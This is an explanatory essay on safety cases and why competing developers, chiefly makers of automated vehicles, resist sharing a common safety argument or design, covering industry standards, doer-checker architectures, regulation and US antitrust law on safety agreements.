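# Why firms resist a common safety case, and how industries came to share designs

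## What a safety case is and what firms would share

A safety case is a document in which a developer or operator argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Aviation firms and operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them. More recently, developers of automated vehicles and frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose AI models) have started writing them.

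Each developer normally writes its own safety case. Some engineers would like competing developers to agree on a common safety case instead, meaning a general safety argument that several firms adopt and fill in with their own evidence. Firms have resisted, arguing that such an agreement would be anti-competitive and would slow innovation. The strength of these objections depends largely on what the firms would share, since people use "common safety case" to mean anything from an agreed outline to an identical braking computer.

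### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective states how safe the system must be, for example by setting a maximum yearly chance of a fatal accident. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if true, together establish that the system meets the objective. Evidence, such as test results or an inspection report, supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds: who uses the system, where, and with what safeguards. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until convinced by the argument.

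The rest of this section uses an invented example. A firm wants to run a driverless eight-seat shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, along two kilometres of public road, in daylight, at no more than 20 km/h. Machine-learning software drives the shuttle. A second, much simpler computer has its own laser scanner, and its only function is to apply the brakes when anything solid is within stopping distance. Engineers call such a device a monitor, a guard or a checker. The objective is for the shuttle to put people at no greater risk than a bus with a human driver on the same route. The top claim is then that the shuttle is safe enough, by that measure, to carry passengers on this route, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h. Three sub-claims support it.

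| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that a reviewer might raise |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has found the hazards that matter on this route | A hazard analysis that outside engineers have reviewed | Did anyone study the route when school lets out? |
| Whatever the driving software does, the monitor stops the shuttle before it hits anything in its path | Records of braking tests on a closed track, wet and dry | Were any of the test obstacles as small as a toddler? |
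| The operator notices when something goes wrong and withdraws the shuttle | Logs from six months of trials with a safety driver aboard | Who will notice a near miss once the safety driver has gone? |

The doubts in the third column matter as much as the contents of the other two. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call such doubts "defeaters" and want developers to look for them and record the answers. They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The shuttle's case fails that test because none of its three sub-claims rules out a passenger falling when the monitor brakes hard. To pass, the firm needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim, supported by evidence, that the sub-claims together deal with every serious way the shuttle can hurt someone.

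Safety cases are largely British in origin and grew out of dissatisfaction with rulebooks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) describes British workplace safety law at the time as a mass of specific rules that lawmakers had added in response to events over some 200 years, and that lagged behind new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set a goal and left open how to reach it, so somebody had to show that a given activity did reach it. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable.

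A checklist for shuttles, by contrast, might require two brake circuits, a horn and an emergency button by each door. An inspector can verify all of that in an hour, but the shuttle may still drive into a cyclist because whoever wrote the list had a human driver in mind. A safety case requires the developer to explain why its particular collection of features is enough. The drawback is that somebody has to judge the explanation. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think safety cases give false assurance, and they find little empirical evidence that the method works, though practitioners mostly believe it does. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases where the document merely rubber-stamps a decision already taken.

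### Six things that firms could share

Sharing vocabulary and notation commits a firm to the least, because a shuttle maker can adopt both without changing its shuttle. Two makers might agree on what counts as a "hazard" or a "near miss", and might both draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a system of labelled boxes that originated at the University of York in the 1990s, according to *Ethical Assurance* (2021). Agreeing on terms is not trivial. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that AI developers use "safety" for a wide range of harms, whereas engineers of critical systems use it only for harm that the system does to its surroundings.

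The acceptance criterion defines how safe is safe enough, and honest firms can disagree widely about it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles, so a shuttle maker could reasonably aim for one death per billion miles and call that ten times better than people. They also quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought ten times better was nowhere near good enough, because Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the target might plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. In their 2025 paper, they call the choice social and political, which makes it awkward for a handful of manufacturers to settle among themselves.

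With a shared argument template, firms agree on the claims and how they fit together, but each supplies its own evidence. Both shuttle makers would claim that hazards have been found, collisions are prevented and failures are noticed, and each would support those claims with its own hazard analysis, track tests and logs. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) provides the top nine levels of such an argument for automated vehicles. The argument starts from the claim that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its operating conditions and divides into three branches: the organisation is sound, the design is safe, and the operator deals with hazards that come to light in service. Whoever adopts the framework sets the acceptance criterion. A less detailed template is a list of chapter headings, such as the one Zenzic drew up for British test sites so that their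 safety cases would follow a consistent approach.

A shared safety concept goes further and covers the design of the machine itself. The safety concept is the technical idea that keeps a design safe, which in the shuttle's case is a simple computer that can overrule a complicated one. Firms can write the idea down as a reference architecture, a published outline of the parts and their connections that anyone can build to. Every shuttle would then have a monitor with its own sensor and its own line to the brakes, but each firm would design its own monitor. In *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of about two decades of research on reusable patterns, Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) distinguish design patterns of this sort (monitoring, redundancy, recovery) from argument patterns. They found little research on how much either kind strengthens a claim of safety.

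Firms could also share the component itself, so that every shuttle carries the same monitor from one supplier or runs the same jointly written code. This saves money and concentrates scrutiny on one device, but it also creates the risk of a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables every system that shares the design.

Test evidence and incident data come last because they expose a firm most. A maker can buy the same monitor as its rival without revealing how often its own shuttles brake for no reason. What such data are worth to the rival varies, and a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby borrow from the philosophy of science helps to see why. For a claim c and a piece of evidence e, the strength of the support is

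[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Let the claim be that firm A's monitor works, and the evidence that firm B's shuttle stopped in time in every test. If the two monitors have nothing in common, B's results are equally likely whether or not A's monitor works, and the measure is zero. If both firms use the same monitor and the same brakes, B's clean record might have a probability of 0.9 if the monitor is sound and 0.2 if it is defective, which gives about 0.64. (The numbers are for illustration.) So pooled test results are valuable mostly to firms that already share a design. Reports of incidents travel better. If B's shuttle fails to see a low trailer, every other maker has a new entry for its list of hazards, whatever its shuttle looks like inside.

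Strictly, the term "general safety case" refers to the argument template. In practice, people often use it to include the safety concept too, sometimes without noticing, because the two are hard to separate.

### Why the argument pulls the design along with it

A template is appealing partly because firms need not argue everything from scratch. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 calls the reusable pieces "theories". Their example is a theory of sound testing. Any firm that relies on tests has to argue that its method of judging the results is correct, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software tested is the software that will go into service, with a side claim that nothing else could spoil the tests. Developers usually improvise this argument inside each new case. Bloomfield and Rushby would have somebody write it once, separately, so that reviewers can examine it properly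 and others can reuse it. A finished theory is an argument with parameters, ideally approved in advance, and whoever writes a new case fills in the particulars.

A theory of emergency braking for the shuttle might start from the distance it needs to stop, which is vt + v²/2a for a vehicle at speed v whose monitor takes a time t to react and whose brakes slow it at a rate a. If the scanner reliably detects obstacles beyond that distance, the monitor prevents collisions with anything standing still. The side claims are that the scanner sees every obstacle above a certain size and that the brakes achieve the rate a on the worst surface of the route. At 20 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 7 metres. A rival's shuttle with the same reaction time and braking needs about 24 metres at 40 km/h. If both scanners are reliable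 to 15 metres, both firms can use the theory, but the second has to slow its shuttle down or buy a better scanner.

A third firm, whose shuttle has no monitor, cannot use the theory at all. Nor can it practically test its driving software for long enough to make up for that. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability report, if a system has run for n hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n is only about even. To support the failure rate expected of airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a firm would have to test for around 115,000 years, or for more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Aircraft makers instead show that they understand the design well enough to be confident that it has few or no faults. Nobody can yet show that for a large neural network, so the argument must rely mainly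 on the architecture, in which simpler parts that engineers do understand surround the network. Such an argument has to include a case for the monitor and for whatever the monitor does when it intervenes, so it fits only designs with a monitor.

A shared monitor concept may not fit every design that has a monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish monitors that engineers can assure by conventional means from those that themselves use machine learning to perceive the world. A shuttle on its own fenced track can rely on a conventional monitor. A shuttle in mixed traffic may need one that recognises pedestrians and predicts their movements, and such recognition can fail badly. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. From 5.6 seconds before the impact, its sensors had variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and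 the software never correctly predicted her path. Simple braking monitors avoid that difficulty, but they intervene abruptly and do not cover every kind of collision. The driving software may also have to reject a safe, quick manoeuvre because it would trigger the brakes. A firm that accepts a shared monitor concept therefore accepts limits on how its product drives.

The top levels of the argument depend less on the vehicle's design. Wagner and Carlan describe their framework as implementation-agnostic, and a claim such as "the operator deals with hazards that come to light in service" applies to almost any vehicle. A template could also offer alternative branches, one for shuttles with monitors and another for makers who claim assurance for the trained network itself. But an agreement that extends further down the argument saves more engineering work and reveals more about the design.

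### Two meanings of "anti-competitive"

In law, an agreement is anti-competitive if it restricts competition between firms, and courts have tests for deciding when it does. In business, people often use the word to mean only "this takes away our advantage". Something can be anti-competitive in one sense but not the other. Suppose the first shuttle maker spent four years perfecting its monitor, and the industry then publishes a reference architecture from which any newcomer can learn most of what the firm knows. The firm has lost some of its advantage, but competition has probably increased. Now suppose the three largest makers write a template that only their own type of monitor can satisfy, and persuade cities to license nothing else. All three makers benefit commercially, but the excluded newcomer has a legal complaint.

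The objection to a common safety case runs these meanings together and adds a point about innovation. Taken apart, it has three premises:

1. The agreement is unlawful, or at least legally risky.
2. It gives away an advantage that a firm has earned.
3. It freezes the design too early.

Each of these reasons can be true without the others, and how strongly each applies depends on what firms would share. None applies much to an agreed glossary. Losing an earned advantage matters a lot if firms would hand over test data or a safety concept, but much less if they would share only the upper levels of an argument. Wagner and Carlan reject the idea of an earned advantage outright and say that safety should be a condition of putting vehicles on the road, "and not a competitive advantage". Their company, Edge Case Research, supports vehicle developers and assesses their safety work, so it had less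 to lose by publishing than a manufacturer would.

Safety engineers themselves are uneasy about freezing standards early. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal in the AI literature to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, since the method exists to allow flexible arguments that suit the particular system, and a mandatory template brings back the rulebook that safety cases were meant to replace. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that developers often see assurance as a drag on innovation, but answer that it can help innovation if it starts at the first stages of design, when engineers can still change the system cheaply in response to what they learn from making the argument.

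## What makers of automated vehicles agreed on and what they refused

Those three premises are easier to find in engineers' accounts of the car industry than in anything the industry has published. No named manufacturer appears to have publicly called a common safety case or safety concept anti-competitive. The claim that manufacturers have done so is second-hand and poorly documented. In their dependability report, Bloomfield and Rushby argue at length for the kind of monitored design that firms might share, but they record no such objection.

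The closest written trace comes from the System Safety mailing list, where engineers and academics discuss accidents and standards. In August 2018 a subscriber, B. J. Martin, wrote that people discussing driverless cars seemed to assume safety arguments would come later. They saw sharing knowledge as the obvious answer, but agreeing on "a set of common safe design requirements" was a "conversation stopper". Gleirscher (2018) quotes the passage in his reply, *Open safety standards for driverless cars*. The passage names no firm, doesn't explain why the conversation stopped, and doesn't use the word "anti-competitive".

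Gleirscher answered from his experience of the car industry. He thought sharing information would help manufacturers answer the safety questions society would ask them, but that it conflicted with market pressure, probably more than in other industries. To agree on a safety argument that deserves confidence, firms would have to reveal "painful/nasty but essential internals". He also expected such arguments to be very expensive, perhaps too expensive for any one maker, even with methods that avoid driving billions of test miles.

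Martin found that people would share knowledge but would not agree on design, whereas Gleirscher saw sharing information as the obstacle. They may have had different information in mind. A maker loses little by telling its rivals that low trailers are hard to see, but a good deal by telling them how often its own prototype failed to detect one.

A third engineer on the same list, Ladkin (2018), argued more plainly in *Open Autonomous Safety concept = hope or idealism?* that companies rarely want outsiders to constrain them, "even though they know they will be". His example of a constraint that firms did accept was ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. He called it de facto mandatory in Europe, because a maker whose automated car had an accident would be in serious trouble if it could not show it had followed the standard. As far as he knew,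 every German manufacturer followed it. But the standard offered almost no help with deep neural networks, which he thought were involved in all the big problems.

None of the three emails mentions competition law. The firms they describe dislike exposing themselves and limiting their options, which makes a common safety case "anti-competitive" in the commercial sense at most. But three emails are weak evidence about an industry, and what firms did from 2019 onwards is a better guide.

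### What the joint efforts shared

In the summer of 2019, eleven companies published *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 157-page report with twelve guiding principles for developing, testing and validating automated passenger cars. The companies were Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars* (2019) reports that Intel's rival Nvidia announced in the same week that it was leading a group of European suppliers working on assessment methods, and that Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing organisation, was drafting its own standard. Each of these competing groups hoped the rest of the industry would follow it.

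VentureBeat noted that Cruise, Zoox, Tesla, Aurora, Pony.ai, Nvidia and Yandex had stayed out, and Waymo was not among the eleven signatories either. Most of the signatories were established car makers and their suppliers, and many of the firms known chiefly for driverless cars were missing. A spokesperson for the coalition said the paper had been "equally open" to anyone who asked to take part. Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Nvidia did not immediately respond to VentureBeat's request for comment, so we can only guess at their reasons. They may have wanted to protect what they knew, and Nvidia, at least, was backing an alternative.

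Firms that trail the leader have more reason to cooperate. The president of nuTonomy, a driverless-car company that Aptiv had bought, had already urged the industry not to compete on safety, because any crash hurts everyone. *Nutonomy President says "let's not compete on safety"*, a blog post about his remark, suggests that companies trailing Waymo might join forces partly to catch up with it.

*Safety First* became an ISO technical report, TR 4804, in December 2020, and ISO followed it with a technical specification, TS 5083, in 2025. An ISO technical report only provides information, so a firm can agree with all of TR 4804 without changing anything.

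The Underwriters Laboratories standard, UL 4600, came out in 2020 with contributions from Philip Koopman, a co-founder of Edge Case Research. It requires each developer to have a safety case but does not prescribe a design. Much of it is a long list of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan paraphrase as "Have you considered this?" A maker that uses only cameras can comply, and so can one that also uses laser scanners, provided that each explains why its choice is safe enough. UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep monitoring after launch through safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if the case claims that the car reliably detects pedestrians, the developer tracks how often it fails to.

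MISRA, a group of vehicle makers, suppliers and consultancies best known for its programming rules, worked on the safety argument itself. Its 2019 guidelines covered only the safety case that ISO 26262 requires, which left out most of what is new about driverless cars. The group has since turned to high and full automation, and its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) sets out a structure of claims for an automotive "personal transport service", covering the vehicle from development and manufacture through operation to decommissioning.

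IEEE 2846 went further into the technical content, and its history shows where agreement became difficult. It grew out of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Intel's subsidiary Mobileye put forward in 2017. The model's simplest rule gives the gap that a car must leave behind the one in front. Suppose the front car, at speed w, brakes at the hardest rate B. The rear car, at speed v, is slow to notice and goes on accelerating at a rate a for its reaction time t, and then brakes at a gentler rate b. The cars do not touch if the gap is at least

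vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B.

Safety depends mostly on the values the maker assumes. With both cars at 72 km/h, a reaction time of half a second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the gap is about 40 metres. If the maker assumes that the car in front cannot brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, and lowers B to match, the gap shrinks to 32 metres. A car that keeps the shorter gap will be more pleasant to ride in, and fewer drivers will cut in front of it, but it will occasionally hit a car that brakes harder than assumed, such as a sports car.

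In January 2021 the draft standard was still titled "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations", and *Coopetition as Enabler for Safe Self-Driving Cars* (Steiner, 2021) described it as the standardisation of Mobileye's model. The standard that IEEE published in 2022 has "Assumptions in Models" in its title instead. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that any such model must make, such as how hard the car in front can brake, and leaves the formula and the numbers to each developer.

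The two remaining efforts each came from a single company. Edge Case Research made public nine levels of argument from Wagner and Carlan's framework. The framework also includes catalogues of patterns for the lower levels and of ready-made performance indicators, but their paper describes neither in detail. So even a company that rejects safety as a competitive advantage published the general part and held back much of the part that saves engineers the most work. In 2023, Waymo published an account of its approach to safety cases and offered it as a blueprint for others. The account explains what kinds of hazard the company considers and how it decides whether its evidence is credible, but it doesn't include the evidence.

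| Effort | Deepest level that firms share | What each firm still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety First* and the ISO documents | Vocabulary and general design principles | The detailed design, the argument and the evidence |
| UL 4600 | The topics that an argument must cover | The design, the argument's structure and how safe is safe enough |
| MISRA's guidelines | An argument template | The design and the evidence |
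| IEEE 2846 | The assumptions behind one part of the argument | The formula and its numbers |
| Edge Case Research's framework | The upper levels of an argument template | The acceptance criterion, the lower levels and the evidence |
| Waymo's 2023 account | One firm's method of argument | Whether to adopt it at all |

None of these efforts sets a maximum accident rate, and none pools test results. Incident data began to circulate in the United States because the federal regulator has required companies since 2021 to report crashes that involve automated driving. Aviation has gone much further. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) recounts that after an Air France A330 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330s and A340s, and other manufacturers tested their own sensors in icy conditions. French and Brazilian investigators shared what they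 found. A robotaxi firm has some reason to fear that kind of openness, but concealment can also hurt it. When a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, the robotaxi dragged her for several yards, and Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city. Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the penalty.

### The doer, the checker and the forum behind them

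TTTech, a Viennese company that makes electronics for safety-critical systems, started an industry forum called The Autonomous to work toward a shared safety concept. Wilfried Steiner of TTTech presented the forum's plans in January 2021 to IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of researchers on dependable computing. He said that each car maker gathers its own chain of suppliers and solves the same safety problem separately. He argued that this works well for ordinary embedded electronics, but that for highly automated driving it is expensive and makes it hard to agree on the state of the art. He proposed that car makers, suppliers, regulators, insurers and academics first agree on a "Global Reference Solution", and that technology companies then build competing products to fit it.

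The concept under discussion is a more elaborate version of the shuttle's monitor. Engineers call it doer and checker, or doer, checker and fallback, and it works like this:

1. The doer, which usually contains most of the machine learning, interprets its sensors and plans a trajectory, meaning a path together with the speed at each point.
2. It passes the trajectory to the checker in an agreed format.
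3. The checker tests it. Would the car hit something, become unstable, leave its lane or break the speed limit?
4. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it while the doer plans the next one.
5. If it fails, or if none arrives, the fallback takes control and brings the car to a safe stop, for instance on the hard shoulder.

The shuttle did not need a separate fallback because braking to a halt from 20 km/h is nearly always safe. A faster vehicle needs a fallback that can still steer after the doer has failed, because stopping in the middle lane of a motorway is dangerous.

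Steiner's slides label the trajectories that pass every check "possibly safe". The checker can reject a path that leads into a wall, but it cannot rule out that someone will step out from behind a van. It also needs data on where the wall is. If it uses the doer's model of the road, any errors in that model carry over, and if it builds its own, it may need machine learning too. Engineers therefore divide the system into fault-containment regions, groups of parts separated so that a fault in one group cannot spread to another. The forum's working group still had to decide, among other questions, how much information may cross those boundaries.

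A rough calculation with invented failure rates shows how much this matters. Suppose the target is one fatal accident per billion miles, or one per 40 million hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. If the doer proposes a deadly trajectory once in 10,000 hours, the checker can miss at most one in 4,000 of those trajectories. But suppose one deadly proposal in a hundred comes when low sun and spray have blinded both sets of sensors, and the checker misses half of those. It then misses at least one in 200 overall, which is 20 times the allowed rate, even if it catches every deadly proposal made in good weather.

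The arrangement still helps, because engineers can build at least some checkers by conventional methods and understand them almost completely, which makes tests more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a component has no faults, a run of n hours without failure makes another 10n likely. Without that prior confidence, the same run gives only an even chance of another n. With it, a firm that needs assurance about the first 100,000 hours of service could test for only 10,000 hours, and use experience from the first year of service to justify the second. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply to components built on machine learning.

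In December 2023 the forum's working group published a comparison of candidate architectures, including single-channel designs, designs in which several channels vote, and versions of doer, checker and fallback. The comparison made a safety concept available to anyone without committing anyone to use it.

TTTech had a commercial interest in the outcome. While the working group discussed what a checker should check, the company was developing its own, the TTTech Safety Co-Pilot, and Steiner said openly that the forum wanted to speed up the formation of a market for safety technology. A car maker could reasonably hesitate to adopt a reference design from a company that hoped to sell it the parts, even if the concept was sound. Steiner called for cooperation "on neutral ground under well-defined rules and regulations", but his slides do not mention competition law. They list precedents for cooperation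 among rivals, including a monitoring concept for engine controllers, and Steiner pointed out that the established examples had standardised existing technology. The new ones were trying to standardise technology that did not exist yet, so there was more reason to worry about freezing a design too early than there had been in the established cases.

### Diversity as a safeguard

Safety is also an argument against a common design. If every maker builds its car differently, a flaw in one design leaves the others running, and a situation that one design handles badly may not cause problems for another. On this view, the industry's variety is a form of protection that a shared safety concept would remove.

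However, a passenger's protection comes from differences between the doer and the checker in the same car, such as cameras in one and radar in the other. Variety between firms does not help a passenger whose car has a defective checker. Bloomfield and Rushby list diversity within a system, along with layered defences and very narrow operating conditions, among the ways to reduce the trust the system places in machine learning. A common safety concept can require such diversity. The forum's list of open questions also included what would be an acceptable strategy for diversity between machine-learning components.

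Diversity also reduces joint failures less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest, because some scenes are hard for every system. Two perception systems that each fail once in a thousand scenes would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. Suppose instead that all the failures fall in the hardest one per cent of scenes, where each system fails one time in ten. Each still fails once in a thousand scenes overall, but the two fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times more often. Firms that train on similar footage and buy similar sensors may well have trouble with the same scenes.

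Variety between firms protects the public from a fault that strikes every car at once, and keeps some cars on the road while one maker grounds its fleet. This is a good reason not to put one supplier's checker in every vehicle, but a much weaker reason not to agree that every vehicle should have one. Variety may even do harm in the mechanisms that hold an architecture together, such as those that keep its computers in step. Bloomfield and Rushby count these among the hardest problems in computer science and want developers to use only well-attested products there, "with no 'homespun' solutions".

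### The case against binding standards

Some firms objected even to rules that asked for much less than a common design. By 2021 the US Department of Transportation was considering rules based on ISO 26262, UL 4600 and ISO 21448, three standards that the industry had helped to write. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot handle the situation. The companies' arguments against binding rules are best known from critics who collected them, so some of their detail or force may be missing. In the critics' account, the companies said that regulation stifles innovation, that the existing standards do not quite fit automated vehicles and a firm's internal methods are better, and that regulators understand the technology less well than the firms do. They also said that rules should test how a vehicle performs, not govern how it is developed, and that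 disclosing test data would give away trade secrets.

Critics reply that whether a rule hampers innovation depends on what it constrains. A federal standard on tyre pressure requires a warning symbol on the dashboard, which hampers the designer of a driverless pod with no dashboard or driver. UL 4600 has no such effect, because it lets developers depart from clauses that do not apply as long as they justify it. New York City requires firms that test on its streets to follow SAE J3018, a standard on the selection and training of safety drivers, which does not limit the technology under test. Process standards therefore leave designers more freedom than many of the performance tests that the companies said they preferred.

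A firm whose internal rules are stricter than the published ones should be able to comply with them at little extra cost. If compliance would be expensive, the internal rules are probably less strict in some respect. A more innocent explanation for the reluctance is that a careful lawyer will advise against promising to follow a standard that nobody requires, since the promise may come up in court after a crash.

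Concerns about trade secrets apply to some safety information but not all of it. Regulators can ask how often a safety driver fell asleep, or how often a test car put a cyclist at risk, without learning how the software works. The answers may be embarrassing, but they are not trade secrets. A full safety case could reveal trade secrets, because its lower levels explain why the design works and where it nearly failed.

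The rebuttal is strong against the companies' position on these three standards, but it does little to settle whether rivals should adopt a common safety concept. Its best point is that the standards let firms choose their own designs, and a common concept would limit that choice. A firm could therefore accept the rebuttal and still refuse to build a checker to someone else's outline.

### What regulators now require

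Regulators have mostly moved towards requiring a safety case from each firm. In the United States, federal vehicle standards still deal mainly with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. In January 2025 the federal road-safety agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine each applicant's safety case and safety management. In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring a safety case from permit applicants. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would require every manufacturer of automated driving systems to prepare one.

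Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a general standard that self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's code of practice already asks organisations running trials to write a safety case and publish a version of it. In the European Union, a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the approval authority to assess the manufacturer's own safety concept and audit its safety management. In January 2026, a United Nations working party endorsed a draft regulation that also relies on a safety case from each manufacturer. Many countries base their vehicle approvals on UN regulations, so this one could make the outlines of those cases more alike than the voluntary efforts have.

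None of these rules and proposals requires competitors to adopt a common safety case. They set a goal or list what a safety case must contain, and each firm argues for its own design to an authority or assessor. A manufacturer can satisfy all of them without showing rivals its test results. It can also do so without a checker if it persuades the authority in some other way that its vehicle is safe enough.

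## How competition law judges an agreement on safety

A firm that prefers to keep its safety work to itself can say that competition law forbids sharing it, and few engineers can challenge that claim. The penalties for breaking the law are severe. The US Department of Justice can prosecute the worst agreements between competitors as crimes, and customers or rivals who lose money through an unlawful agreement can sue for three times their loss. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Neither system makes a general exception for safety, but both judge an agreement mainly by its effect on competition, so they treat an agreed outline for safety arguments very differently from an agreed launch date.

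### The two tests of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes "every contract" in restraint of trade illegal. American courts read this as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains someone. A baker who promises Monday's bread to one café, for example, cannot sell it to another. The courts have two ways of identifying unreasonable restraints.

The per se rule covers agreements that nearly always damage competition and rarely do anything else, such as agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. A plaintiff has to prove only that the firms made the agreement. The court will not consider evidence that the price was fair or that the industry needed relief from competition.

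For other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and study the market in question. The Supreme Court described the steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) and *NCAA v. Alston* (2021):

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. Higher prices, lower output or worse quality would show it directly. Otherwise the plaintiff can show that the firms have market power and explain how the agreement lets them use it.
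2. The firms must then show that the agreement also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved the same benefit by substantially less restrictive means.

Some courts then weigh the remaining harm against the remaining benefit. Suppose a small shuttle maker sues its larger rivals over an argument template that its design cannot satisfy. The small maker would have to show harm, for instance that cities had stopped buying from it and were paying more for shuttles. The rivals might answer that cities can now compare shuttles on the same basis. The small maker could reply that a template with an alternative branch for its design would have helped cities just as much.

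Despite its name, the rule of reason does not admit every reasonable argument for a restraint, only arguments about its effect on competition. Justice John Paul Stevens explained this in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), using an English case of 1711 in which a man who sold his bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer, for a limited time and only in that area. The neighbourhood lost a possible rival baker for a while, but such promises encourage people to build up businesses, because a bakery is worth more to a buyer if the seller cannot reopen across the street. The engineers asked the Court whether a gain in safety could count in the same way.

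### The engineers who refused to quote a price

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked for government, industry and private clients. In 1964 it adopted an ethical rule that barred members from giving a client any figure, in dollars or days of work, that would let the client compare engineers on price before choosing one. The client was supposed to choose an engineer by background and reputation and then negotiate a fee. If they could not agree, the client could negotiate with another engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and, failing that, withdraw from the job.

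The US government sued the Society in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but defended itself on grounds of public safety. It argued that designing an economical structure takes more testing and calculation than designing a wasteful one, so engineers who had to win work with the lowest bid would skimp on the design. Clients would get more expensive buildings, some of them dangerous.

The trial court condemned the rule without investigating whether any of this was true. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case to decide whether it should have investigated, and in April 1978 held that it need not. The rule did not fix prices as such, but it stopped all bidding, on simple jobs as well as complicated ones, and for experienced clients as well as novices. The Court needed no elaborate study of the industry to see the harm. (Later courts have cited the case as an early example of a "quick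 look", a shortened form of the rule of reason for agreements whose harm is obvious.)

The safety defence made matters worse for the Society, because a ban on bidding could protect the public from cut-price engineering only if it kept fees higher than they would otherwise be. The Society was therefore asking the Court to accept that competition was the danger, which Stevens called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and the Court counted safety among the qualities that competition improves. An exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the act, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if defective. An industry that wanted an exemption could ask Congress for one, as farmers' cooperatives and insurers had.

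Five of the eight justices who took part joined the whole opinion. Justice Harry Blackmun, with Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was unlawful but wanted to leave open whether benefits other than more competition could ever justify a profession's rules. The majority still allowed a client to decide that quality mattered more than price, and an engineer to refuse to quote before understanding the job, as long as each decided alone. The Society could also ask the trial court to allow a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids.

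### Safety agreements after the ruling

The ruling threatens agreements that make people safer only by making firms compete less. One way to identify them is to ask whether the agreement would still improve safety if it had no effect on price, output or the choice of products. The ban on bidding would not, but a common argument template would, because a shuttle maker that argues its case more carefully will find more hazards, however hard it competes for the hospital's contract.

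The opinion does not make such a template unlawful. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court noted with approval that lower courts had upheld safety-related marketing restrictions, provided they had no anti-competitive effect and served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public, or itself from liability. This gives firms only limited reassurance, because the decision cited there concerned a manufacturer's restriction on its own wholesaler, and courts are more suspicious of agreements between rivals.

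An agreement on safety can break competition law even if it leaves firms free to set their own prices and output. Firms compete on safety, so an agreement not to exceed a certain level of it restrains competition. An agreed minimum is less worrying because firms can still compete to exceed it, although it may keep out a cheaper product that some customers would have preferred.

Lawyers disagree about how competition law should treat an agreement that saves lives but restrains competition to some extent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' views on whether rivals may agree to slow down for safety, using AI firms as the example. One contributor objected to any weighing of lost competition against safety, saying that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, that competition agencies have no expertise in it, and that other social goals would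 soon be weighed too. Another thought the rule of reason could handle the legitimate cooperation that firms currently need.

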